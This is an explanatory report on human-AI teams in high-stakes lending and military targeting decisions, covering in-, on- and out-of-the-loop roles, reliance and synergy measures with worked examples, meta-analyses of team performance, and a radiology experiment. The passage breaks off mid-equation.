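# Human-AI teaming in high-stakes economic and national security decisions: the evidence on performance and oversight

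## Human-AI teams, their roles and how their performance is measured

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision or a product. In a bank, a credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a loan officer uses the estimate and the rest of the file to decide whether to grant the loan. In a military headquarters, image-recognition software marks a truck in drone footage as a probable missile launcher, an analyst checks that identification against other intelligence, and a commander decides whether to strike. The quality of these decisions depends on the software, the people, and how the people use the software's output.

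Some researchers reserve the word "team" for a closer relation. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report *Human-AI Teaming*, requires teammates to be interdependent, so a soldier's helmet and map don't qualify even though the soldier relies on them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected that the team metaphor would mislead users about what a machine can do, and preferred terms such as "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the metaphor but conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of a good teammate and that a human should stay in charge. The broad definition also covers the looser relation studied in many experiments, in which a person consults software.

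### Who decides, and who watches

People and AI systems share decisions in three main ways. In the first, the AI advises and a person decides, as in both examples above; software used this way is called a decision-support system. In the second, called selective automation, they divide the work, as when a bank's model approves the clearly sound applications by itself and passes the doubtful ones to an officer. In the third, the AI acts and a person supervises. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides supervision into monitoring, which means noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to stop or change what the system does. A supervisor can monitor well and still be unable to intervene, for example after spotting a mistaken strike ten seconds too late to stop it.

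The roles can also be reversed, with the AI limiting the human. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee credited the system with saving several lives and warned that it might make pilots complacent.

Military writers describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the process that leads to a decision to use force. *Reentering the Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, defines three such positions. When a human is in the loop, the machine cannot decide without human input. When a human is on the loop, a person observes the machine's decision and can intercede. When a human is out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone's involvement at the time. The terms also apply to lending. A loan officer who must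 sign every loan is in the loop, and one who can cancel an automatic approval before the money leaves the bank is on the loop. If the bank reviews approvals only in a yearly audit, its staff are out of the loop. Under selective automation, a bank can have its officers in the loop for doubtful applications and out of the loop for easy ones.

The US Department of Defense uses the words more narrowly. Its Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A missile that guides itself after launch counts as "human in the loop" if an operator chose the target. The directive also requires that every system allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control,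 and a commander can exercise much of that judgment before the weapon is switched on.

For this reason, a former Pentagon official writing in the defence magazine War on the Rocks proposed dropping the loop vocabulary, which falsely implies that a person is always watching. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. In the opening example, for instance, an analyst and a commander both approved the truck as a target, so the missile had a human in the loop, but software had already chosen which trucks they would look at. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

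### The four outcomes of advice

When an AI advises and a person decides, the advice is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Mistake (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Mistake (over-reliance) | Correct decision: the person has caught an AI error |

Automation bias makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, and algorithm aversion makes them more likely to reject correct advice. A single mistake is not evidence of either. If a system is right nine times in ten and nothing in the case file contradicts its recommendation, a person who accepts it may have acted sensibly even if it turns out to be wrong.

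When a loan officer agrees with a model's recommendation to refuse a loan, her agreement alone is not evidence that she relied on the model, because she might have refused the loan anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases where the person's first judgment differs from the advice. To find those cases, experimenters have to record the person's judgment before showing the advice.

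### A thousand applications

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 200 from people who would default and 800 from people who would repay. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A miss is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false alarm is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Working alone, the officer judges 80% of each group correctly, which results in 800 correct decisions, 40 misses and 160 false alarms. The model alone judges 90% of each group correctly, which results in 900 correct decisions, 20 misses and 80 false alarms.

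If their errors are independent, both are right on 720 applications (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000) and both are wrong on 20. The model alone is right on 180, and the officer alone on 80. Advice can change the decision only in these last 260 cases, where they disagree. If the officer accepts two thirds of the right advice in them (120 of 180) and rejects half of the wrong advice (40 of 80), the team decides 720 + 120 + 40 = 880 applications correctly.

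*Beyond AI advice* (2026) states the general rule. Write *H* for the person's accuracy alone and *A* for the AI's. In cases of disagreement, let *r* be the share of right advice that the person accepts and *w* the share of wrong advice. Then

team accuracy = *HA* + *H*(1 − *A*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *H*)*Ar*

which here gives 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.88. The team beats the officer, which is augmentation, and falls short of the model, so there is no synergy, the term for beating both. Compared with the model alone, the officer gained 40 decisions by rejecting wrong advice and lost 60 by rejecting right advice.

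Cruder measures would make this team look better than it is. Its final decisions match the model's recommendation in 900 of 1,000 cases, and it follows 93% of all correct advice, but only 67% of the correct advice that contradicted the officer's initial judgment. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten scored reliance over all cases, ten looked at how people handled advice that conflicted with their own judgment, and two used another scheme. The same behaviour can therefore produce quite different reliance figures.

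The formula also allows a comparison between arrangements. *Beyond AI advice* considers a rule under which the officer and the model judge separately and a second officer, who is as accurate as the first, settles their disagreements. In the example, the second officer gets 80% of the 260 disputed cases right, or 208. This raises the total to 928, above the model's 900, without anyone becoming more accurate. The rule requires paying a second officer to review about a quarter of the cases, and the gain depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Applications that are hard for a model are often hard for an officer too. In the extreme case, the officer errs on every application that the model gets wrong, so she can never correct it.

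### When one error costs more than the other

A second officer uses the same model and is as accurate alone as the first, but she is lenient. She never accepts advice to refuse an applicant she would have approved, and she accepts five in eight recommendations to approve an applicant she would have refused. Of the 200 future defaulters, she approves 36 against the model's advice, 10 on its advice whom she would have refused alone, and 4 whom both she and the model judged safe, which makes 50 misses. Of the 800 good borrowers, she refuses 54 against the model's advice and 16 whom the model also recommended refusing, which makes 70 false alarms. Her team also makes 880 correct decisions.

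In this example, a default costs the bank $10,000 and wrongly refusing a borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. For comparison, the same counts can describe 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are missile launchers and 800 are civilian trucks. A false alarm then means marking a civilian truck for attack, and in the last column it counts as much as ten missed launchers.

| | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Cost in lending | Cost in targeting (one missed launcher = 1) |
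|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 | 40 | 160 | $560,000 | 1,640 |
| AI alone | 900 | 20 | 80 | $280,000 | 820 |
| Team with the first officer | 880 | 24 | 96 | $336,000 | 984 |
| Team with the lenient officer | 880 | 50 | 70 | $570,000 | 750 |

In lending, the lenient officer's team has a weighted error 70% higher than that of the other team with equal accuracy. Its weighted error is also slightly higher than that of a person without AI, although it makes 80 more correct decisions. In targeting, the order reverses, and the same habits produce the lowest weighted error in the table, below that of the AI alone. So whether a team achieves synergy can depend on how the evaluator scores it. The weight of ten is arbitrary, and a commander bound by the law of war may not simply trade civilian trucks against launchers, but plain accuracy also involves a weighting, because it treats the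 two errors as equally bad.

The weight given to each type of error also determines how much evidence a decision needs. If *p* is the probability that an applicant will default, refusing the loan is cheaper when *p* × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). With the bank's costs, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With the targeting weights, an analyst should mark a vehicle only when the probability that it is a target exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

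Signal detection theory separates this threshold (the criterion, *c*) from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, *d′*). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the example of two forensic analysts whose results look identical even though their AI tools have led them to require different amounts of evidence. The two loan teams differ on both measures. The first has a *d′* of 2.35 and a neutral criterion of 0. The lenient team has a *d′* of 2.03 and a criterion of 0.34, so it requires more evidence before refusing a loan. It is worse at telling good borrowers from bad, and it matches the first team's accuracy only because four in five applicants are good borrowers, whom a lenient team is more likely to approve.

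Supervision can be measured in a similar way. Suppose the model decides all 1,000 applications and a supervisor reverses 40 of its 100 errors, but also 30 of its 900 correct decisions. The result is a net gain of 10 correct decisions. Counting only the errors she caught would put the gain at 40, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for measuring together how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

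### What different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments come closest to filling in all these cells. The experimenter knows the right answers, decides when the AI errs, and can record a participant's first judgment before the advice appears. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 recorded that judgment. When a loan officer opens a file with the score already on the screen, there is no record of a first judgment. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Such experiments can establish that an effect exists and what triggers it, but they are weak evidence of its size among credit officers or targeting analysts.

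Survey scenarios describe a situation and ask people what they would do. They can reach soldiers and officials whom researchers could not put through a live trial, but they record only what people say they would do when they face no risk. Field experiments randomly assign AI support in a real workplace and measure the results, which makes them the best guide to cause and effect on the job. Banks and employers can run such experiments, but an army could not ethically randomise which strikes a human checks.

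A system that performs well under controlled conditions may not do so in the workplace. The National Academies committee cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons its evaluators discovered only on site.

Operational data, the records that organisations keep as they work, cover many real decisions but include outcomes for only some of them. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but never which of the people it refused would have repaid. The bank with the lenient officer would see its 50 bad loans but none of its 70 false alarms. Targeting records have a similar gap, since a launcher that nobody flagged may never enter them. Incident reports supply details that statistics lack, including who saw what and how much time they had. They show how a failure can happen but not how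 often, because nobody writes a report on the decisions that went well.

Secrecy widens these gaps. Banks treat their models and loan records as proprietary, and armed forces classify their systems and the results. Outsiders may learn of a wrongful strike from journalists or an inquiry without learning how many recommendations the same software made that month or how often analysts rejected them. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

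Most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis date from 2023 to 2025 and used weaker systems than those of late 2026. The arithmetic above holds for any system, but the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice may be different for newer systems. Better AI also makes these rates harder to measure. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the officer in the example would face only eight cases in 1,000 where she was right and the model was wrong, too few to judge how well she catches its errors.

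The National Academies report describes what military researchers did not know in 2021–22, before chatbots came into general use. The committee found no model that could quantify which features of a human-AI team matter most. It also found that Pentagon testing made no explicit provision for AI blind spots, and that the department had no system for periodically checking whether an AI still suited its operating conditions. It called for test sites that included real-world uncertainty and a repository where users could log unexpected behaviour. The committee sorted its research objectives into horizons of 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 years, but said it could not fully rank them because all were important. It expected people to monitor AI systems poorly, with their attention elsewhere during normal operation. One objective was therefore to find ways to help supervisors "on the loop" notice a rare event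 and understand the situation quickly enough to act.

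## Does a human-AI team beat its better member?

In the lending example, the officer and the model together judged 88% of applications correctly, against 80% for the officer alone and 90% for the model alone. A bank that compares the team only with the officer will conclude that the model is a success. It must also test the model alone to learn that adding the officer lowers accuracy. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that compare teams with humans alone, but far fewer that also test the AI alone. In those that do, teams on average performed better than the human alone but worse than their better member.

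### Two standards of success

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applies the two standards from the lending example: augmentation (the team beats the person alone) and synergy (the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone).

An early draft of the 2024 paper called augmentation "weak synergy". The authors changed the name after a referee objected that people also do better with Google or PowerPoint, and that synergy should mean a benefit to both sides (Nature Human Behaviour, *Peer Review Information*).

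An employer who can choose between a person, an AI and a team needs to know whether the team achieves synergy, because without it either the person or the AI could do the job better alone. Augmentation is the relevant standard where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to software, which many people believe is the case for the use of force.

Experiments score performance in accuracy, minutes, grades and other units. To combine them, meta-analysts convert each comparison into Hedges' *g*:

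*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and *s* is their pooled standard deviation, √{[(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)}, for groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people. The factor *J*, approximately 1 − 3/[4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9], corrects an upward bias in small samples.

Suppose 50 officers with the model average 88%, 50 without it average 80%, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then *J* is 0.992 and *g* is 0.79. Comparing the assisted officers with the model alone, which scores 90%, gives a *g* of about −0.2 using the same standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 places the average assisted person above about 69% of unassisted people, but *g* does not measure what the difference is worth in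 money or lives.

### The same AI accuracy with opposite results

Vaccaro and colleagues use a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong as an illustration. In one task, people had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%, so the team did better than the human but worse than the AI. In another task, people classified pictures of birds with the same interface and an AI that was also 73% accurate. People alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, so the team beat both of its members.

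The two groups differed in how well they used the AI's advice. The estimates here assume that the person's and the AI's errors are independent, and that the team is right whenever both would have been right alone. In the review task, exactly one of them is right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% overall accuracy, the team must have chosen correctly in about 60% of those cases, while always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of them. In the bird task, exactly one is right in about 36% of cases. The team must have chosen correctly in about 86% of those, compared with 61% if people had always trusted themselves.

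Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The results fit this hypothesis, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The 74 papers they kept, out of 5,126, contained 106 experiments and 370 effects (an effect is one comparison on one measure). Most of the AI systems were predictive models rather than generative ones. On average, teams did better than humans alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (synergy, *g* = −0.23).

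The average team therefore performed between its two members, beating the weaker one by 1.14 and trailing the stronger one by 0.23. A press release from the authors' university, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), described this more loosely as a failure to surpass AI systems working alone. Compared with the AI in every experiment, including those where the AI was the weaker member, teams were ahead by 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.62. On average, teams fell short only against the better member, which was the AI in 249 of the 370 comparisons and the human in 121.

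In decision tasks scored by accuracy, teams beat both members in 140 of 315 comparisons. The most important difference was which member was stronger alone. Teams outperformed the human alone by an average *g* of 0.46 when the human was stronger. When the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than the human alone by 0.74.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 in creation tasks such as writing text. The creation average came from only 34 effects and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two task types was significant. The paper's proposed explanation is that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well, while in most decision experiments the human and the AI each make the whole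 decision, so one answer is redundant.

Tasks with numeric data had the worst synergy in the dataset, at −1.08, while tasks with images averaged 0.07. This contrast may matter for both lending and targeting, since loan files consist largely of numbers and targeting analysts work largely with images. However, the numeric result rests on only 24 effects, and it may simply mean that the AI was far better than people at those tasks. Participants' expertise made no significant difference to synergy, which weakens the objection that teams fall short only when their human members are amateurs.

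In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, an AI classified the images where its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and a person classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. This combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI summaries of online posts produced worse summaries (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8).

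### The 2026 successor on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and gave most of the work to AI agents. They started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then looked up the papers that each qualifying paper cited and the papers that cited it, and by October 26 the collection had grown to 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra read the full texts, kept 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. The process repeats on a schedule, so the published estimates change as new papers appear.

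| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly predictive | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effects for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Variation in synergy beyond sampling error (*I*²) | 97.7% | 93.8% |

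The two collections share almost no studies, so their agreement is strong evidence that the pattern is not limited to older AI. In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which the study described as a possible sign of progress. The newer estimate gives no indication that the rise continued.

The synergy figure rests on far fewer experiments than the number of papers suggests. Its 171 effects come from 54 experiments, while the augmentation figure draws on 451. Most published experiments on generative AI therefore can't show whether the AI would have done better alone. The 54 may also be unrepresentative, since researchers who suspect that the AI is stronger have more reason to test it alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

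With an *I*² of about 94%, nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular bank or headquarters. To explain these differences, the meta-analysis tested one feature of the experiments at a time. Teams that divided the work between human and AI did better on both standards (*p* = 0.005 for augmentation and 0.031 for synergy). This supports what the 2024 paper had proposed from three experiments, but it does not show which cases should go to which member, or that dividing the work causes the gain. Researchers may divide the tasks that are easy to divide. The *p*-values are also not corrected for the number of features tested.

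As in 2024, augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger member. It was also larger when the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no difference in the earlier data. Crowd workers gained less than other participants, so experiments with them may understate how much AI would help loan officers or analysts.

The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review often takes many months, the AI systems studied in these papers are older than the agents that read the papers. Small experiments reported larger augmentation than large ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

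The checks on the agents were also limited. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an auditing agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 30 more. The auditor agreed with 90% of screening decisions and 83% of inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even when a check of 30 papers finds no mistakes, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain them.

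### Does the yardstick make teams look worse?

Both meta-analyses compare the team with whichever member scored higher in the same experiment. Scores depend partly on luck, so the higher of the two tends to be the luckier one.

Suppose the person, the AI and the team all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the measured accuracies of the person and the AI each have a standard error of 2 points. The higher of these two measurements will average 81.1%, because the expected maximum of two independent, normally distributed measurements exceeds their common mean by the standard error divided by √π. The team will therefore appear, on average, 1.1 points worse than its better member, although it is equally accurate. With 25 people per group and a standard deviation of 10 points between individuals, this gap is a *g* of about −0.11.

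The method biases estimates of synergy downward, and neither paper describes a correction. But the bias is substantial only when the two members are nearly equal. If one is truly 5 points better, the expected distortion is about 0.04 points. In the 2024 data, synergy averaged −0.54 when the AI was stronger, a shortfall several times what chance would produce in groups of 25. The bias probably exaggerates the averages of −0.23 and −0.35, but it is unlikely to account for all of either. An experimenter can largely avoid the bias by using half of the data to identify the better member and the other half to measure that member's score.

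The bias also makes positive results more convincing, because it works against the team. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model on inventory decisions, with a conventional optimisation algorithm supporting both. Across three versions of the problem, people who also had the language model's help scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better member's 0.484 (*p* = 0.0001).

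### Gains in conversation, losses from wrong advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report much better results for people who talked with a chatbot. They re-analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone, then others with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

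Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are augmentation as this report uses the term, because the comparison is with people working alone. Both teams also met the stricter standard of beating their better member, since each outperformed its model alone as well as people alone. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

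People improved even on questions that their chatbot alone got right in no more than half of its attempts. Their log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.80, enough to raise a 50% chance to 69%, though some of this gain may come from chatbots that happened to give the right answer. On questions that the chatbot got right more than half the time, the gain was 1.40, enough to raise a 50% chance to 80%.

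Better evidence comes from cases where both the person and the AI were likely to be wrong. On these, teams beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.9 to 8.1), a gain that choosing the better partner's answer would not have produced.

People were also selective about whose answer to trust. Riedl and Weidmann examined the 1,395 cases in which a participant wrote down an answer before consulting the chatbot and only one of them, the participant or the chatbot, was right. They added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that people adopted. The sum is 1 for someone whose choice doesn't depend on who is right, whether that person always defers, never defers or tosses a coin. The participants' sum was 1.47. The loan officer in the earlier example, who kept half of her correct judgments and accepted two thirds of the model's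 correct ones, has a sum of 1.17.

To see whether one-way advice has the same effect, Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. Its 1,621 participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Most saw the AI's answer and confidence, usually with an explanation, but could not ask it questions. On average, the team beat both the person and the AI in all three tasks. On book reviews, for example, the team scored 91.2%, compared with 87.7% for people and 84% for the AI.

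But on all 23 items where the AI was wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people who didn't. On book reviews, they lost 10.9 points on those items and gained 6.3 on the others. Because the AI was right 84% of the time, they still had a net gain of 3.5 points (0.84 × 6.3 − 0.16 × 10.9). A bank or an army that looked only at the average would not notice that the advice had made its staff worse at the cases the AI gets wrong. Riedl and Weidmann also checked whether the teams' advantage would hold with different questions of the same kind. It did for both types of review but not for the LSAT, where the estimate rests on only 20 questions.

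Even with conversation, people sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. By the model's estimate, this happened on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. With GPT-4o, most of these cases were on questions where the AI itself was right.

#### A separate skill

Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. Even on a cautious reading of the higher figure, at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability is unrelated to solo ability. A bank that picks the officers who are most accurate alone to work with a model may not get its best teams.

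People with more collaborative ability tended to write messages that took account of what the AI knew and needed to be told. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what another mind knows "theory of mind". A language model rated each person's messages for it, and the ratings predicted how well people performed with the AI but not how well they performed alone. This is a correlation, and people who write clear prompts for some other reason might both get high ratings and perform well with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals because most people answered only three questions alone.

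#### Why the results are compatible

Results varied widely across the experiments, so an average of −0.35 is compatible with large gains in some of them. The Llama result fits the 2024 pattern, because people were the stronger member and the team outperformed both. GPT-4o is an exception, because the team outperformed both even though the AI was stronger.

The most likely reason is how people interacted with the AI. In most of the older experiments, they received a finished answer that they could accept or reject, so a wrong answer could only mislead them. In a conversation, people can ask for the intermediate steps, find the mistake, or use a helpful formula that the chatbot supplied but misapplied.

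None of these studies randomly assigned people to conversation or one-way advice on the same questions, and the two datasets differ in their AI systems, tasks and participants. Conversation alone is also unlikely to be enough for a team to beat its better member. Teams using generative AI in the 2026 meta-analysis did worse on average than their better member, although many of those systems were presumably chatbots.

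### What changes when the AI is much stronger

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and the systems of late 2026 are far more capable. As AI improves, more tasks move into the group where the AI is the stronger member, which is where teams have so far fallen short of it. The formula for team accuracy shows why this group is difficult. Subtracting *A* from both sides gives

team accuracy − *A* = *H*(1 − *A*)(1 − *w*) − (1 − *H*)*A*(1 − *r*)

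with *H*, *A*, *w* and *r* as in the lending example: the accuracy of the person and of the AI alone, and the shares of wrong and right advice accepted in disagreements. The first term counts the AI errors that the person catches, and the second counts the correct advice that she rejects. The loan officer had 80 errors to catch and 180 correct decisions she could spoil. If she catches half of the errors, the team still matches the model when she rejects up to 40 of the 180, or 22%.

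If the model is right 99% of the time, those numbers become 8 and 198. If she again catches half, she can reject at most 4 of the 198, or 2%. To beat the model, she would have to accept nearly everything it recommends and still catch its rare mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy on 952 test questions. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority vote of a group of people was correct on 49.9%. Only the people were right on 85 questions (8.9%), so always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. A rule that combined the answers using confidence thresholds reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, out of a possible 8.9.

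*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* assumes that no combination of human and AI could correctly answer the 211 questions that both sides got wrong. This is true if the team chooses between finished answers, but may not hold if the partners work out a new answer together. On questions that both partners were likely to miss, the most skilled collaborators in Riedl and Weidmann's data scored about 7 points higher than perfect selection would have. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.2 to 13.5, and it may be smaller with a model that leaves people less to add.

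In a review published by Nature Human Behaviour, a referee of the 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues predicted that human-AI teams would rarely beat the AI on average as the technology improved. The referee did not think this made people unnecessary, because they stay involved in high-stakes decisions to guard against rare but very serious errors, which barely affect average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this was important and proposed measures that weight each type of error by its severity, but they could not test with their data whether people catch the serious ones.

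The experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives a partial answer. When the AI was wrong, any correct team answer had to come from the human. The teams' overall scores imply that they corrected at least 45% of the AI's errors on book reviews, 31% on beer reviews and 12% on the LSAT. These are minimums because they assume that the teams were right whenever the AI was. On the items the AI got wrong, people without its advice would have scored 11 to 14 percentage points higher. So an analyst who sees a civilian truck already labelled as a launcher may still reject the label, but she is less likely to identify the truck correctly than a colleague who sees the same footage without the label.

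## Which cases should go to the human, the AI or both?

A less accurate partner can improve a team's decisions if it is right in some of the cases where the stronger partner is wrong. It may have information the other lacks, as when a loan officer learns in an interview that an applicant is about to lose his job. Or the two may have the same information but make different mistakes.

A human and an AI can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is enough on its own to justify treatment. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each have an independent finding that is 150 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. Either finding alone raises the probability of disease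 to only 13%, but together they raise it to 96%.

### When the partners make the same mistakes

In the lending example, the officer's errors were independent of the model's, so she was right about 80 of the 100 applications that the model got wrong. Letting a second officer settle disagreements led to 928 correct decisions. The table shows what happens if officers tend to miss the same applications as the model. The model and each officer are as accurate as before, and the two officers' errors are related only because both officers tend to miss the applications that the model gets wrong.

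| Model errors that each officer also makes | Correct if the bank always picked the right partner | Correct if a second officer settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 (independent errors) | 980 | 928 |
| 50 of 100 | 950 | 900 |
| 100 of 100 | 900 | 889 |

When officers share half of the model's errors, the second officer adds nothing to the model's own 900. If they share more than half, the bank would do better to use the model alone.

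The bank in this example knows how accurate its model is, but people often use AI on new problems without knowing this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can still be sure of benefiting. In their basic model, she and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity. She knows only that the covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth is at least *δ*, and that the covariance between the AI's errors and her own is at most *γ*. Let *ν* be the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. A rule that gives the AI some positive weight is certain to reduce her mean squared error if and only if

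*γ* < *δν*

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive *δ* is enough. If they are positively correlated, a more skilled person will find the condition harder to meet. With *δ* = 0.3, someone whose estimates are 40% noise can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.12, but someone whose estimates are 10% noise can tolerate only 0.03. A person who knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth could benefit from any information in them that she didn't already have.

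Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Partners who share information can also make each other's decisions worse. Suppose one in five trucks in an area is a missile launcher. An analyst sees a long canister on a truck, a feature 20 times as common on launchers as on civilian trucks. The odds that the truck is a launcher rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. Under the weights used earlier, this is below the 91% at which she should mark the truck.

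An AI examining the same footage detects the canister and also a short wheelbase, which is half as common on launchers as on civilian trucks. It puts the odds that the truck is a launcher at 2.5:1, a probability of 71%. Because the AI's evidence includes all of hers, the analyst should lower her estimate to 71%. If she treats its evidence as independent, she counts the canister twice. She then multiplies her own odds by ten (20 × ½), arrives at 50:1, or 98%, and marks the truck.

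Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the theoretical model of Amin and colleagues, its effect depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the AI helps even a person who makes the mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, so she should see its advice only once it is accurate enough to outweigh the double-counting. With high overlap, it is never best to give her the AI's advice. She should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

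### The radiology experiment

The clearest measurement of this mistake comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. To show how the AI's advice changed judgments, some radiologists assessed the same patient with and without it, in most cases at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

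The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With its help, the radiologists moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they agreed with the specialists no more often, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4%, though part of that gain may have come from the specialists having seen the history too.

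The average of zero concealed gains and losses. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' judgments:

log odds with AI = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds without AI)

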